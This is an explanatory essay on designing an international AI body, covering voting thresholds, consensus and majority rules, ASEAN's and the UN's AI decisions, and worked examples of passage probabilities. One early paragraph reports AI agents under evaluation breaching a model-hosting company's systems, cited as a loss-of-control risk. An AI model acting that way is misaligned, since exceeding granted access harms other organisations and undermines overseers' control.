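# Institutional models for international AI coordination, and what regional organisations can teach them

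## What an international AI body would decide, and the choices in its design

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) means governments trying to settle some questions about the technology together, such as which safety tests developers must run, or who pays for computing power in countries that have little of it. They can do this through a treaty, an informal club of ministers or a permanent organisation with its own staff. Even governments that share an aim must decide who votes, how many must agree, and whether a state that voted no has to comply. They are far apart on these points. The diplomats who chaired the first United Nations (UN) Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, wrote afterwards that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in NYU Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the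 IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

### Why states might coordinate

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue for international action on advanced AI, meaning highly capable, general-purpose systems. Some of the risks cross borders. Someone in one country can use a model from another to write malicious software and aim it at a third, so a government that regulates only its own developers still leaves its citizens exposed. National rules can also clash, and a developer may keep its product out of a country if it finds the rules costly or distrusts the protection against misuse and theft. Access is also uneven, since many of the societies that could gain most from the technology lack the computing power and trained people to use it.

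In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), the agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concluded from this that a local failure could spread across organisational and national boundaries, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The incident shows agents getting from one organisation into another, but serious harm across borders is a plausible inference by the Panel.

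Governments care at least as much about unequal access. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs' summary of the Geneva meeting published by the UN Innovation Network, lists divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions among the factors that determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. A body set up to close those divides needs money to spend, while one set up to prevent accidents needs some power to forbid. A state may want one of these bodies and have no interest in the other.

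Suppose states wanted to agree on a threshold of dangerous ability, say at finding and exploiting holes in software, above which no developer may release an advanced model without agreed safeguards. They would have to choose a test, set the score that counts as dangerous, and decide who runs the test (the developer, a national regulator or international inspectors), what happens after a bad result, and who may change the score when models improve. The threshold would mainly burden the few countries with leading developers, though everyone would face the risks if it were too lax. The NYU centre made a similar proposal in its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), which called for the first two UN Dialogues to produce a global framework for evaluating frontier AI (the most capable models) and a mechanism to make national regulations work together.

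### Seven functions, and which of them must bind

States might want other things from an AI body besides a threshold. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new institutions and sorts them into seven models by function. The table pairs each function with an existing organisation that proposals often cite. The last column shows what the function requires of states.

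| Function | Existing model | Does it need binding decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | No. Experts assess the evidence and governments choose the policy. |
| Building political consensus and setting norms | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | No. Voluntary principles are enough. |
| Coordinating policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Sometimes. Uniform technical rules need legal force; advice and model laws do not. |
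| Enforcing standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Yes. Inspectors need a state's legal consent before they arrive. |
| Stabilising relations and responding to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | In part. States can share warnings voluntarily, but a duty to report accidents must bind them. |
| Joint research | European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN) | Among members, on budgets and on access to results. |
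| Distributing benefits or access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Only where access comes with conditions. |

The safety threshold falls under several rows. A scientific panel could establish what a test measures, a political forum could recommend a score and a regulatory body could write both into a standard, all before anyone had the power to stop a release. *AI Global Governance* (Canales, McDonald and Barber, 2024) reaches a similar ordering by assessing seventeen existing and proposed governance mechanisms for their effects on human rights. It concludes that scientific research, risk monitoring and coordination should come first, while the remaining functions need more agreement among states. The draft relies on public documents and a small number of interviews, but its ordering is what one would expect, because the functions it puts first mostly require little of governments.

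Critics cited by Maas and Villalobos object that a forum for political consensus can produce joint statements that have little effect if they aren't binding. But the IAEA, the most popular model for a body with real powers, gained its powers gradually. States founded the agency in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, gave it a leading role in non-proliferation with the treaty of 1968 and strengthened its powers of verification only in 1997. Some proposals aim to achieve enforcement sooner. In a plan by Trager and colleagues that the review describes, an international body would certify each country's oversight of AI, and members would put up trade barriers against countries without a certificate, so the threat of losing market access would serve some of the purpose that inspections serve for nuclear material.

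### Membership, votes and thresholds

Political scientists studying the design of such bodies often start from *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001), which describes institutions along five dimensions. Membership is who belongs, and scope is which issues the institution covers. Centralisation is how much a common body does for the members, such as gathering information or policing the rules. Control is how members steer the institution, above all by voting, and flexibility is how far its rules can adapt when circumstances change. For the safety threshold, the corresponding choices are whether the United States and China both join, whether the rule covers military systems, who runs the tests, who sets the score, and how fast members can revise it.

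The three argue that states deliberately choose these features to suit how many actors there are, how much they disagree over dividing the gains, how hard the rules are to enforce and how uncertain everyone is. If they are right, every comparison between organisations becomes harder to interpret. A body that decides slowly may have a bad voting rule, or its founders may have chosen a cautious rule because the subject was already contentious.

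Control depends on how many votes each member has and on the threshold, which is the share of votes a decision needs. Most organisations give every state one vote. Under weighted voting, members have different numbers of votes, usually based on contribution, usage or size. A simple majority is anything over half. A qualified majority is a higher threshold, often based on both the number of states and their population. In the Council of the European Union (EU), where governments vote on laws, a decision usually needs the support of 55% of members representing 65% of the EU's population.

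The effect of a voting threshold depends on how votes are distributed. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (Forethought, 2026) describes how the International Monetary Fund weights votes largely by the size of economies and requires 85% for amendments to its charter. Any member with more than 15% of the votes can therefore block an amendment alone. Only the United States has that many, so it has a veto even though no clause names one. Forethought's informal review suggests that about 45% of intergovernmental organisations in the decades after the Second World War used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes, although many apply different rules to different kinds of decision.

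Unanimity requires every member to vote for a decision, while consensus requires only that no member present formally objects. If seven of ten states favour a proposal on the safety threshold and the other three do not care enough to vote, it passes by consensus but fails under unanimity. A single opponent can block the proposal under either rule, but under consensus it has to object openly.

Many international organisations leave routine business to a council on which only some members sit, and the make-up of that council can matter more than the voting rule of the full assembly. Maas and Villalobos summarise a plan by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman for an AI agency that would copy this structure from the IAEA, where a Board of Governors oversees operations continuously and a General Conference of all members meets once a year.

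### Secretariats and treaties

A secretariat is the permanent staff that prepares, carries out and sometimes proposes an organisation's decisions. A secretariat with little authority books rooms and circulates papers. One with more authority can collect data, inspect facilities or draft the proposals on which members vote, and drafting gives it some influence over the result even without a vote. The Maas and Villalobos review describes a plan for AI by a researcher named Gutierrez, in which a forum of states would decide by supermajority, a technical secretariat could issue alerts about dangerous systems, modelled on Interpol's red notices, and an arbitration board would hear developers who wanted to contest an alert. The review leaves open whether a new AI body should decide by consensus or by simple majority.

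Another design choice is the legal form. A binding instrument, normally a treaty, creates obligations under international law. A non-binding one, such as a declaration or a guide, records what governments intend. Treaties take effect in stages. Negotiators first adopt the text, which fixes its wording. Governments then sign it. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not bind a state to the treaty, but it does oblige the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. Entry into force is the moment when the treaty becomes legally binding, as defined in the glossary of DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry. Many treaties require a minimum number of ratifications before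 they enter into force.

Many states can sign a treaty before enough ratify it for it to take effect. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* but only one ratification, by the EU. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to the legal journal eucrim. It therefore did not yet bind anyone. It is a framework convention, which means that it sets general duties, establishes a meeting of the parties, and leaves the detail to later protocols or national law.

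A state that ratifies a treaty with a majority voting rule agrees in advance to accept decisions it may later vote against, whereas under unanimity or consensus it agrees to each decision separately.

### Why people look to regional organisations

A regional organisation is a standing body of states from one part of the world. People who design AI institutions look to such bodies because states have most often pooled decisions with their neighbours, and some of the bodies have decades of votes, disputes and broken promises to study. In a survey reported by Forethought, people who work at international organisations associated regional membership with more legitimacy and better problem-solving than global membership. The survey measured perceptions, so it is weak evidence that regional bodies are better at solving problems. Law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, whose work Forethought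 summarises, predict that groups of similar states will accept lower voting thresholds. A rule that suits such a group might therefore fail in a body that has to include the United States, China and a hundred poorer countries. This is a question of transferability, meaning whether a rule that works in one organisation would have similar effects in another with different members and tasks.

A new AI body would join many existing institutions and initiatives. At the UN in December 2026, the Global Dialogue was preparing for its second meeting in May 2027, the Scientific Panel was publishing briefs, the cultural agency UNESCO had a recommendation on AI ethics and the International Telecommunication Union ran a yearly summit. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, as Stan (2026) reported in *World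 AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. Among regional bodies, the EU had a binding AI Act, the Council of Europe had its convention, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had voluntary guides, the African Union had a continental strategy and the League of Arab States had an ethics charter. The OECD had a set of AI principles, the G7 group of rich democracies had its Hiroshima process, and the G20, the BRICS countries, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC had each issued statements or plans. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a survey by the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, covers most of these. A separate series of AI summits met in India in February 2026 and moves to Geneva in 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

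There are five competing views on what to build next. Some favour consensus and point to ASEAN and the UN, where governments that distrust each other keep negotiating. Others want binding majority votes, as in the EU. A third group would give the leading AI powers extra votes or a veto, and cites Intelsat, which ran communications satellites, and ITER, the international fusion project. A fourth prefers a framework treaty that becomes stricter over time, modelled on the Council of Europe's convention. The fifth would keep the existing overlapping bodies and improve how they work. Much of the disagreement is about four questions that evidence can help answer: how much consensus slows decisions, what an independent secretariat adds, whether outvoted states comply, and whether a design that works in one region works elsewhere.

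## How voting thresholds trade speed against protection for the outvoted

Most arguments about how many states should have to agree go back to *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. They imagined a person choosing a voting rule for a group without knowing which proposals will come up later. As Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013), in *The Value of Formalism*, explain, this person weighs two kinds of cost. Decision costs are the time and concessions needed to reach the required level of agreement, and they rise with the threshold because supporters have to win over more people. Exploitation costs, which Buchanan and Tullock called external costs, are what a member loses when others adopt a decision against its interest. These fall as the threshold rises, and they reach zero at unanimity if nobody votes for their own loss. If a decision needs k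 votes,

total cost (k) = decision costs (k) + exploitation costs (k)

and the best threshold is the k with the smallest total.

Buchanan and Tullock expected the time and effort needed to reach agreement to climb steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs six votes out of ten, its supporters can drop a member who asks too much and turn to another. If it needs all ten, every member can demand concessions for its vote. In the earlier example of a safety threshold for advanced AI models, a government with a leading developer could use a unanimity requirement to hold up the rule until it won an exemption. A simple majority would allow governments with no AI industry to adopt a rule that keeps that developer's best model off the market.

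One organisation may therefore need several thresholds, with the highest for decisions that can do a member serious harm. The assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO), for example, needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a convention or amend its constitution, but a simple majority for most other questions (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, *Voting rights in treaties*, 2024). The WHO counts only yes and no votes, so abstentions reduce the number of yes votes needed. In a body of 193 states that used the same method, 60 abstentions would reduce a two-thirds majority from 129 votes to 89.

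Founders can also limit the harm to outvoted members without changing the voting threshold. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, but according to Forethought, the powerful states expected to be outvoted there, so they made sure its resolutions would not bind them. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), most amendments took effect once two-thirds of members had accepted them, but only for the members that had.

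### Differences among members, and patience

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply the same reasoning to states. They blame the poor state of existing voting rules less on great powers than on an intellectual problem: it is hard to design a rule that both lets a group decide efficiently and protects its members' legitimate interests. (Their own suggestion is quadratic voting, where a member can buy extra votes at a total price equal to the square of the number bought. They concede that it may be too unusual to adopt soon.)

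Posner and Sykes add two factors to the model. One is heterogeneity, meaning that some states gain more than others from collective decisions or lose more from bad ones. The other is the discount factor, which measures how much weight a government gives to the future. A government with a high discount factor is patient, and can accept losing a vote today if it expects to win others later. Posner and Sykes expect thresholds to be lower when states are similar and when they are patient. Since they expect richer states to be more patient, they also predict that organisations of rich states will have lower thresholds than poor or mixed ones.

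The OECD and NATO are counterexamples to this last prediction, because both consist largely of rich states and Forethought lists both under unanimity. This is partly because similarity has two opposing effects. Like-minded members lose less when they are outvoted, which favours a low threshold, but they also reach unanimity more easily. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, modelled organisations with no outside power to enforce decisions and found that the first effect is stronger. In their model, members who are more likely to agree on future issues can sustain majority rule under a wider range of conditions.

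Their model also gives a formula for the threshold. Suppose two countries would each receive a benefit of 1 from a joint action that costs one of them 0.5 and the other 1.2. One gains 0.5, the other loses 0.2, and together they are 0.3 better off. If neither knows in advance which of them will be the loser, both should want a rule that lets the action go ahead. More generally, if each supporter gains g and each opponent loses l, the group as a whole comes out ahead when the share in favour is at least

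l / (g + l).

If an opponent loses as much as a supporter gains, the right threshold is half. It rises to two-thirds if the opponent loses twice as much, and to 90% if the opponent loses nine times as much. In a group of 11, unanimity is right only if an opponent loses more than ten times what a supporter gains. People seem to understand this roughly. In the experiment in *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, participants chose a voting rule after seeing the spread of possible gains and losses but before learning their own. On average they moved the threshold in the right direction, though imperfectly, and their choices captured more of the available gains than a fixed simple majority did.

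The formula assumes that losers go along with the result. If nobody can force them to, Maggi and Morelli find that the best workable rule depends on the discount factor, which is the weight governments give to future payoffs. Above a critical value, the best rule is usually some form of majority, and below it, unanimity. At intermediate values, an organisation may do best with unanimity for high-stakes issues and majority votes for the rest. The discount factor in their model also reflects how long governments expect to stay in the organisation and how often it decides. An AI body that revised its test scores every few months would give a state that lost one vote an earlier chance to win the next than a body that agreed one treaty a decade.

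This reasoning depends on members not knowing which side of future votes they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock warned that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into predictable coalitions, one of which has a clear advantage when the rules are written. That fairly describes AI, because the United States and China can already foresee that a limit on advanced models would fall mainly on their companies.

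### A worked example

Suppose each state accepts a proposal with probability 0.95, independently of the others. All n states then accept with probability 0.95ⁿ. The table compares unanimity with a two-thirds rule and with a rule from the International Renewable Energy Agency, which normally treats consensus on matters of substance as reached if no more than two members object (Gould 2016, *What Consensus?*).

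| Number of states | All must accept | Up to two may refuse | Two-thirds must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (ASEAN) | 57% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 27 (EU) | 25% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 37 (about the size of the OECD) | 15% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 193 (UN) | 0.005% | 0.3% | over 99.9% |

If all 27 governments in a group must agree, a proposal that any given one would almost certainly accept fails three times out of four. Letting proposals pass despite two refusals prevents most of those failures, but makes almost no difference in a group of 193.

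The two-thirds column shows high chances of passing only because each state's 95% chance of accepting is far above two-thirds. If each state accepts with probability 0.6, a two-thirds rule succeeds about 30% of the time among 11 states and only 3% of the time among 193. The share in favour stays close to 60% in a large group, but a few lucky votes can push it past two-thirds in a small one. Dixon and Holden (2009) argue in *Amending the Constitution* that the fixed supermajorities needed to amend the United States constitution have become harder to reach as the voting bodies have grown. Dougherty and colleagues find that, as the threshold rises, the chance of passing a proposal stays near one, drops steeply over a short range and then stays near zero.

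Consensus is easier to reach than strict unanimity, because a state that mildly dislikes a proposal can keep quiet. If four out of five unwilling governments do so, the probability that each state objects falls from 0.05 to 0.01. A group of 27 then adopts the proposal 76% of the time, and a UN-sized group of 193 does so about 14% of the time. Both rates are much higher than under strict unanimity.

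Suppose instead that the states vote as three like-minded blocs, each of which accepts with probability 0.95. Unanimity then succeeds with probability 0.95 cubed, or about 86%, whether the blocs contain 11 states or 193. The chance of unanimity therefore depends much more on the number of distinct interests than on the number of states. Blocs make a two-thirds majority slightly less likely, though. With 27 states in three equal blocs, at least two blocs must accept, which happens about 99.3% of the time. If the states voted independently, failure would be almost impossible, because it would take ten separate refusals.

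The EU is a real bloc of this kind. Several treaties let one EU delegate cast a vote for each member state that belongs to the treaty, up to 27, even if those states have sent nobody. But states that share a delegate may still disagree. Schouten and colleagues describe how EU governments split over a 2019 WHO resolution on the transparency of medicine prices. Italy introduced it, while Germany, Sweden, Denmark and the United Kingdom, then still a member, at first opposed it. An estimate that assumed a single European vote would have been too optimistic in that case.

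### Bargaining, refusal and staying out

In the example, each proposal gets only one vote, but real negotiators amend a failed text and bring it back. Dougherty and colleagues simulated this with 100 voters in three groups, one likely to lose from the first proposal, one likely to gain and one in between. With a single vote and no amendments, the proposal almost never passed at thresholds above about 60, so any of those thresholds protected voters as well as unanimity did. When a failed proposal could return and each round improved it by the same amount for everyone, the threshold with the lowest total burden on a typical voter was 95. When the improvements shrank from round to round, some thresholds needed up to 60 rounds and the best threshold fell to 82. Making each round ten times as burdensome pushed it much lower still. Each extra round would be similarly burdensome if governments had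 to revise an AI rule while the models it covered kept improving.

In another simulation, each revision helped two groups and hurt the third, which held half the votes. Raising the threshold increased exploitation costs over part of the range, because the text that passed was worse for the losers than the first draft. So a higher threshold protects a minority only if the amendments move the text closer to what that minority wants.

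Side payments let the states that gain from a decision compensate those that lose. Suppose 26 states would each gain 1 from a proposal and the last would lose 10. The winners could pay the loser 10 and still have a combined gain of 16, so the proposal could pass even under unanimity. In Maggi and Morelli's model, payments also make outvoted members less tempted to ignore a majority decision, although they do not remove the temptation when governments care little about the future. However, a state that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate its loss.

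When decisions require consensus, a state also has a reason to block one decision to get what it wants on another. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) opens with an example. During the 2011 intervention in Libya, France wanted to keep political control of the campaign outside NATO. Turkey wanted NATO to take full control, to restrain France, and used the alliance's consensus rule to block operational planning. A model that only gives each state a probability of accepting a proposal cannot capture this linkage, because Turkey's answer depended on what it could get on a different question.

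States can refuse to join an organisation. A government weighs the expected disadvantages of membership against those of acting alone, and a voting threshold that is too low can drive away members the body needs. Blake and Payton cite the International Bauxite Association, a group of aluminium ore producers. Australia, the only developed country among the founders, wanted unanimity, and the others agreed in order to keep it. Italy, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany rejected the 1982 law of the sea convention. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) trace the industrialised states' opposition to the part that created an authority for mining the deep seabed. Voting was only one of the issues there, but the developed countries had protested against majority rules that would put them in a permanent minority. An AI body would face the same risk with the countries that host the leading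 developers.

### What founders have chosen

Blake and Payton collected the founding rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations created between 1944 and 2005, and Forethought drew its rough split between majority, unanimity and weighted voting from their data. Blake and Payton estimate that a body with about five founding members has a 50% chance of adopting unanimity, if it deals with neither security nor economics and has no major power among its founders. The chance falls to about 25% at 15 members and close to zero above 40, where the chance of majority rule exceeds 90%. This pattern mostly fits the cost model, since founders of large groups seem to avoid the decision costs of unanimity.

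Voting rules also vary with an organisation's subject. A focus on international security raises the estimated chance of unanimity by 48 percentage points, as one would expect when a bad decision could threaten a state's survival. Banks and funds are 76 points more likely to use weighted votes, and organisations that regulate a commodity are 30 points more likely. These bodies depend on a few large lenders or producers, who can demand more votes as a condition of joining. Having a major power among the founders adds 8 points. An AI body could be large, have a security task and depend on a few members, so these averages suggest different voting rules for it.

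Classifying each organisation by a single voting rule leaves out much of how it makes decisions. Blake and Payton recorded the founding rule for ordinary business in each organisation's highest body, which does not cover councils, special majorities or informal habits. They also found no voting rule for 68 of their intended 334 organisations, and those with a recorded rule probably over-represent economic bodies and organisations with a major power among their founders. Experts disagree even about well-known organisations such as the WTO. Maggi and Morelli put its rule-making under unanimity, Posner's *Voting rules in international organizations* lists it among bodies with some form of supermajority, and Forethought describes its normal rule as consensus with a majority vote as a fallback.

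The most serious objection is that Blake and Payton coded consensus as unanimity. Gould coded the two separately for 219 organisations and found that strict unanimity was the least common rule. Consensus was the main rule in 27% of the organisations founded between 1945 and 1989, but in 60% of those founded between 1990 and 2012. The two datasets share only 90 organisations, so some of the difference in results may come from which organisations each one covers. Still, a rise in unanimity that Blake and Payton report could be a rise in consensus, and the worked example suggests that the two rules can perform very differently in a group of 27.

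Gould argues that democratic governments like consensus because it lets them bargain without a recorded vote that their citizens could hold against them. The statistical support is modest, and weaker once the analysis accounts for how rarely banks use consensus. Gould also found no clear difference between regional organisations and others in their use of consensus, except that Western European ones were less likely to use it.

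## The case for consensus: ASEAN and the United Nations

Gould explains the spread of consensus by the fact that it spares governments a recorded vote. Its defenders would instead point to how it protects the weakest members. A small state cannot threaten to close its market or withhold its money, so the right to object may be most of the influence it has. If nobody can overrule it, it can join before it knows what the organisation will decide. This protection matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a government with few experts may not understand how a technical proposal will affect it until long after the meeting.

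ASEAN is the usual example of governments working by consensus. Five governments founded it in 1967, a year after Indonesia ended an armed campaign against Malaysia and two years after Singapore and Malaysia separated. Kishore Mahbubani, a former Singaporean diplomat, and the writer Jeffery Sng credit the region's later peace partly to a habit of consultation and consensus (*musyawarah* and *mufakat* in Indonesian). The peace also had other causes, including a shared wish for economic growth, so it is hard to tell how much the habit contributed.

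Defenders also argue that governments carry out what they have accepted. Before a government lets a text pass, its ministries have normally checked that they can live with it, which helps an organisation that has no court or sanctions. (They may also comply because the text asks little of them.)

The remaining argument is that talks held by consensus survive rivalry between states. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI backed by more than 120 other states (United Nations, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). A Chinese-led resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity passed that July, also without a vote. When the Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI, Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the consensus "sends a strong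 signal to the world" that the UN was still relevant. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) describes the agreement as a substantive step towards global governance at a time when consensus is hard to find.

Some governments value consensus even when they would easily win a vote. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (a large bloc of developing countries), regretted that anyone had called a vote on such an important matter, as did Mexico. Their side then won 117 to 2.

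However, consensus probably protects weak states less than its defenders suggest. Every state has the same formal right to block a decision, but it has to object openly to use it. A state that depends on a larger partner for aid, loans or computer chips may decide to keep quiet, while the larger partner can object without that pressure.

### How ASEAN takes a decision

The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007), in force since December 2008, makes consultation and consensus the basic principle of ASEAN's decision-making (Article 20). Suppose a member proposes the safety threshold for advanced AI models from the earlier example. Officials first circulate a draft and sound each other out, mostly in private, so that no government has to reject a neighbour's proposal in public. If the draft survives, it goes to the responsible ministers, and the threshold passes without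 a vote if none of them objects.

If a member state objects, the ministers can soften the text, shelve it or send it up to the ASEAN Summit, the meeting of heads of state and government. Under Article 20, the Summit "may decide how a specific decision can be made". The leaders could choose to break the deadlock by a vote, but they also work by consensus, so a government that feels strongly enough can block the move to a vote.

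Article 21 adds some flexibility by letting members carry out economic commitments under a formula known as "ASEAN minus X", in which those that are ready go ahead and the others join later. ASEAN has used it to open up trade in services, for example. But members need a consensus to use the formula, so a reluctant state can not only stay out but also stop the others from going ahead under ASEAN's name. The formula also covers only economic commitments, so it would apply to a digital trade rule on AI but might not apply to a threshold that governments justified on security grounds. Fulcrum's *The Myanmar Crisis and the Challenge of Maintaining ASEAN Consensus* notes that proposals to extend the formula to other subjects have so far failed.

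Serious breaches of the Charter also go to the Summit. Hao Duy Phan, a legal researcher at the National University of Singapore, describes two later additions, a 2010 protocol on settling disputes about the Charter and 2012 rules for referring non-compliance to the leaders. Since the leaders decide by consensus, a state accused of a breach could in principle block its own punishment.

ASEAN's response to the coup in Myanmar suggests that the effect of a consensus rule depends on what happens when members disagree. In October 2021, eight months after the army seized power, ASEAN's foreign ministers discussed whether the junta's leader should attend the next summit. They found no consensus for inviting a political representative from Myanmar, so the chair invited a non-political one, and Myanmar sent nobody. Because the ministers required consensus to invite a political representative, rather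 than to exclude one, the junta's critics could block the invitation.

The same choice would matter a great deal in an AI treaty, because two consensus rules can have nearly opposite effects. If developers may release a model unless all members agree to stop them, the government of any leading developer can protect its company by refusing to agree. If all members must approve a model before its release, the most cautious government decides whether it is released.

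### What ASEAN has agreed on AI

ASEAN's main texts on AI are voluntary. In February 2024 its digital ministers endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which is mainly for organisations that build or use AI in commercial, non-military settings. Its seven principles include transparency, fairness, security and accountability. The practical part draws heavily on Singapore's national framework. A company estimates how likely a system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, then chooses how closely people should control it. A person has to approve each high-risk decision, but the system can make trivial ones alone.

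In January 2025, the ministers added an edition on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The edition covers risks such as false answers, deepfakes, leaks of private data and copyright infringement, and recommends policies on testing, incident reporting and marking the origin of content. The ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap, also from 2025, sets out steps for governments up to 2030 and allows for the large differences in their starting points.

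All ten ASEAN members at the time endorsed the 2024 guide, including Singapore, which already had a national AI framework, and Laos and Myanmar, which had few specialised AI institutions. (Timor-Leste became the eleventh member in October 2025.) Neither edition of the guide requires anyone to report on its use, so it is hard to measure how many companies follow it or whether it has changed their behaviour.

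Two further projects would give ASEAN more than guidance. Governments began negotiating a Digital Economy Framework Agreement in 2023 and announced at the October 2025 summit that they had substantially concluded it, with signature planned for 2026. The agreement would be legally binding, but it mainly covers digital trade, payments and data flows, and treats AI mostly as an emerging topic for cooperation. Because it is an economic agreement, "ASEAN minus X" could apply to it. At the same summit, ASEAN's leaders backed an AI safety network, which Malaysia had promoted as that year's chair. Such a network can pool research and expertise, but it cannot order developers to do anything.

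Some politicians in the region have wanted binding rules. Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, said at Davos in January 2024 that his country would propose a common legal framework for AI when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. Vietnam passed its own AI law in December 2025. Supporters of ASEAN's voluntary approach can fairly count this in its favour, because a weak common text leaves members free to adopt stricter rules. But such a text does not protect a stricter member from the AI systems its neighbours allow.

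### The UN's Panel and Dialogue

Unlike ASEAN, the UN General Assembly can fall back on a vote, and most questions need only a simple majority. Diplomats usually try for consensus first, but any state can ask for a recorded vote. A single objector can therefore prevent consensus but cannot block a text that has the required majority.

In September 2024, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact that the UN should have a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the details from January 2025, and the General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution on 26 August that year. The United States let the AI resolution through, although it was willing to break consensus at the same meeting. The UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that the United States insisted on a vote on cooperation with a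 group of former Soviet states, and was the only member to vote against it.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for both bodies. The Scientific Panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they produce a summary report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can assess the evidence on a danger without telling governments what to do about it. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

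The Secretary-General, rather than a committee of governments, drew up the list of members after an open call. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026) reports that more than 2,600 people applied and that two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed them. The Assembly then voted on all 40 names together. Ukraine had serious reservations about the Russian nominee, whom its delegate linked to a state-owned bank, but it could not reject a single name, so it abstained. If the Assembly had needed a separate consensus on each expert, any government could have blocked any of them.

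The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets for up to two days a year. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Most of the world's governments attended, though the attendance counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states.

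The meeting's output is not binding. Under the resolution, two co-chairs write a summary of each Dialogue, and the states do not vote on it. The 2026 co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. The UN Innovation Network lists the four areas where they saw "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation.

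The agreement on human rights looks weaker in governments' own statements. Writing in EJIL: Talk!, the legal scholars Yohannes Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns found that the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement to the meeting, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law. The omissions do not necessarily mean opposition, since the speeches were short and all these governments had let the 2025 resolution pass with human rights on the Dialogue's agenda. Still, two co-chairs can record a convergence that the states themselves might have struggled to put in writing. The three scholars think that access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, is the subject most likely to lead to real commitments.

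### When the UN voted

The Assembly's consensus on AI weakened over the following year. The table gives the main decisions.

| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | US-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Adopted without a vote |
| August 2025 | Creation of the Panel and the Dialogue | Adopted without a vote |
| Late 2025 | Resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons | 118 for, 9 against |
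| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's 40 members | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance, in committee | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstentions |

The vote on nuclear weapons best supports the case for consensus. The United Nations lists France, Israel, North Korea and Russia among the nine opponents, and the United States also voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. These states have most of the world's nuclear weapons, and the resolution does not bind them. The majority put its concern on record, which may be of some use later, but it could not make these states change how they use AI.

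In February 2026 the majority had more to gain, because it was setting up a body that could work without the objectors. The US delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. American allies in Europe voted in favour, Newsday reported. The Secretary-General's list of proposed experts included two from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

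The UN created the Panel by consensus in 2025, but six months later it needed a majority vote to appoint any members, so the Panel is only partly a success for consensus. Under ASEAN's rule, the American objection would have been enough to stop the appointments.

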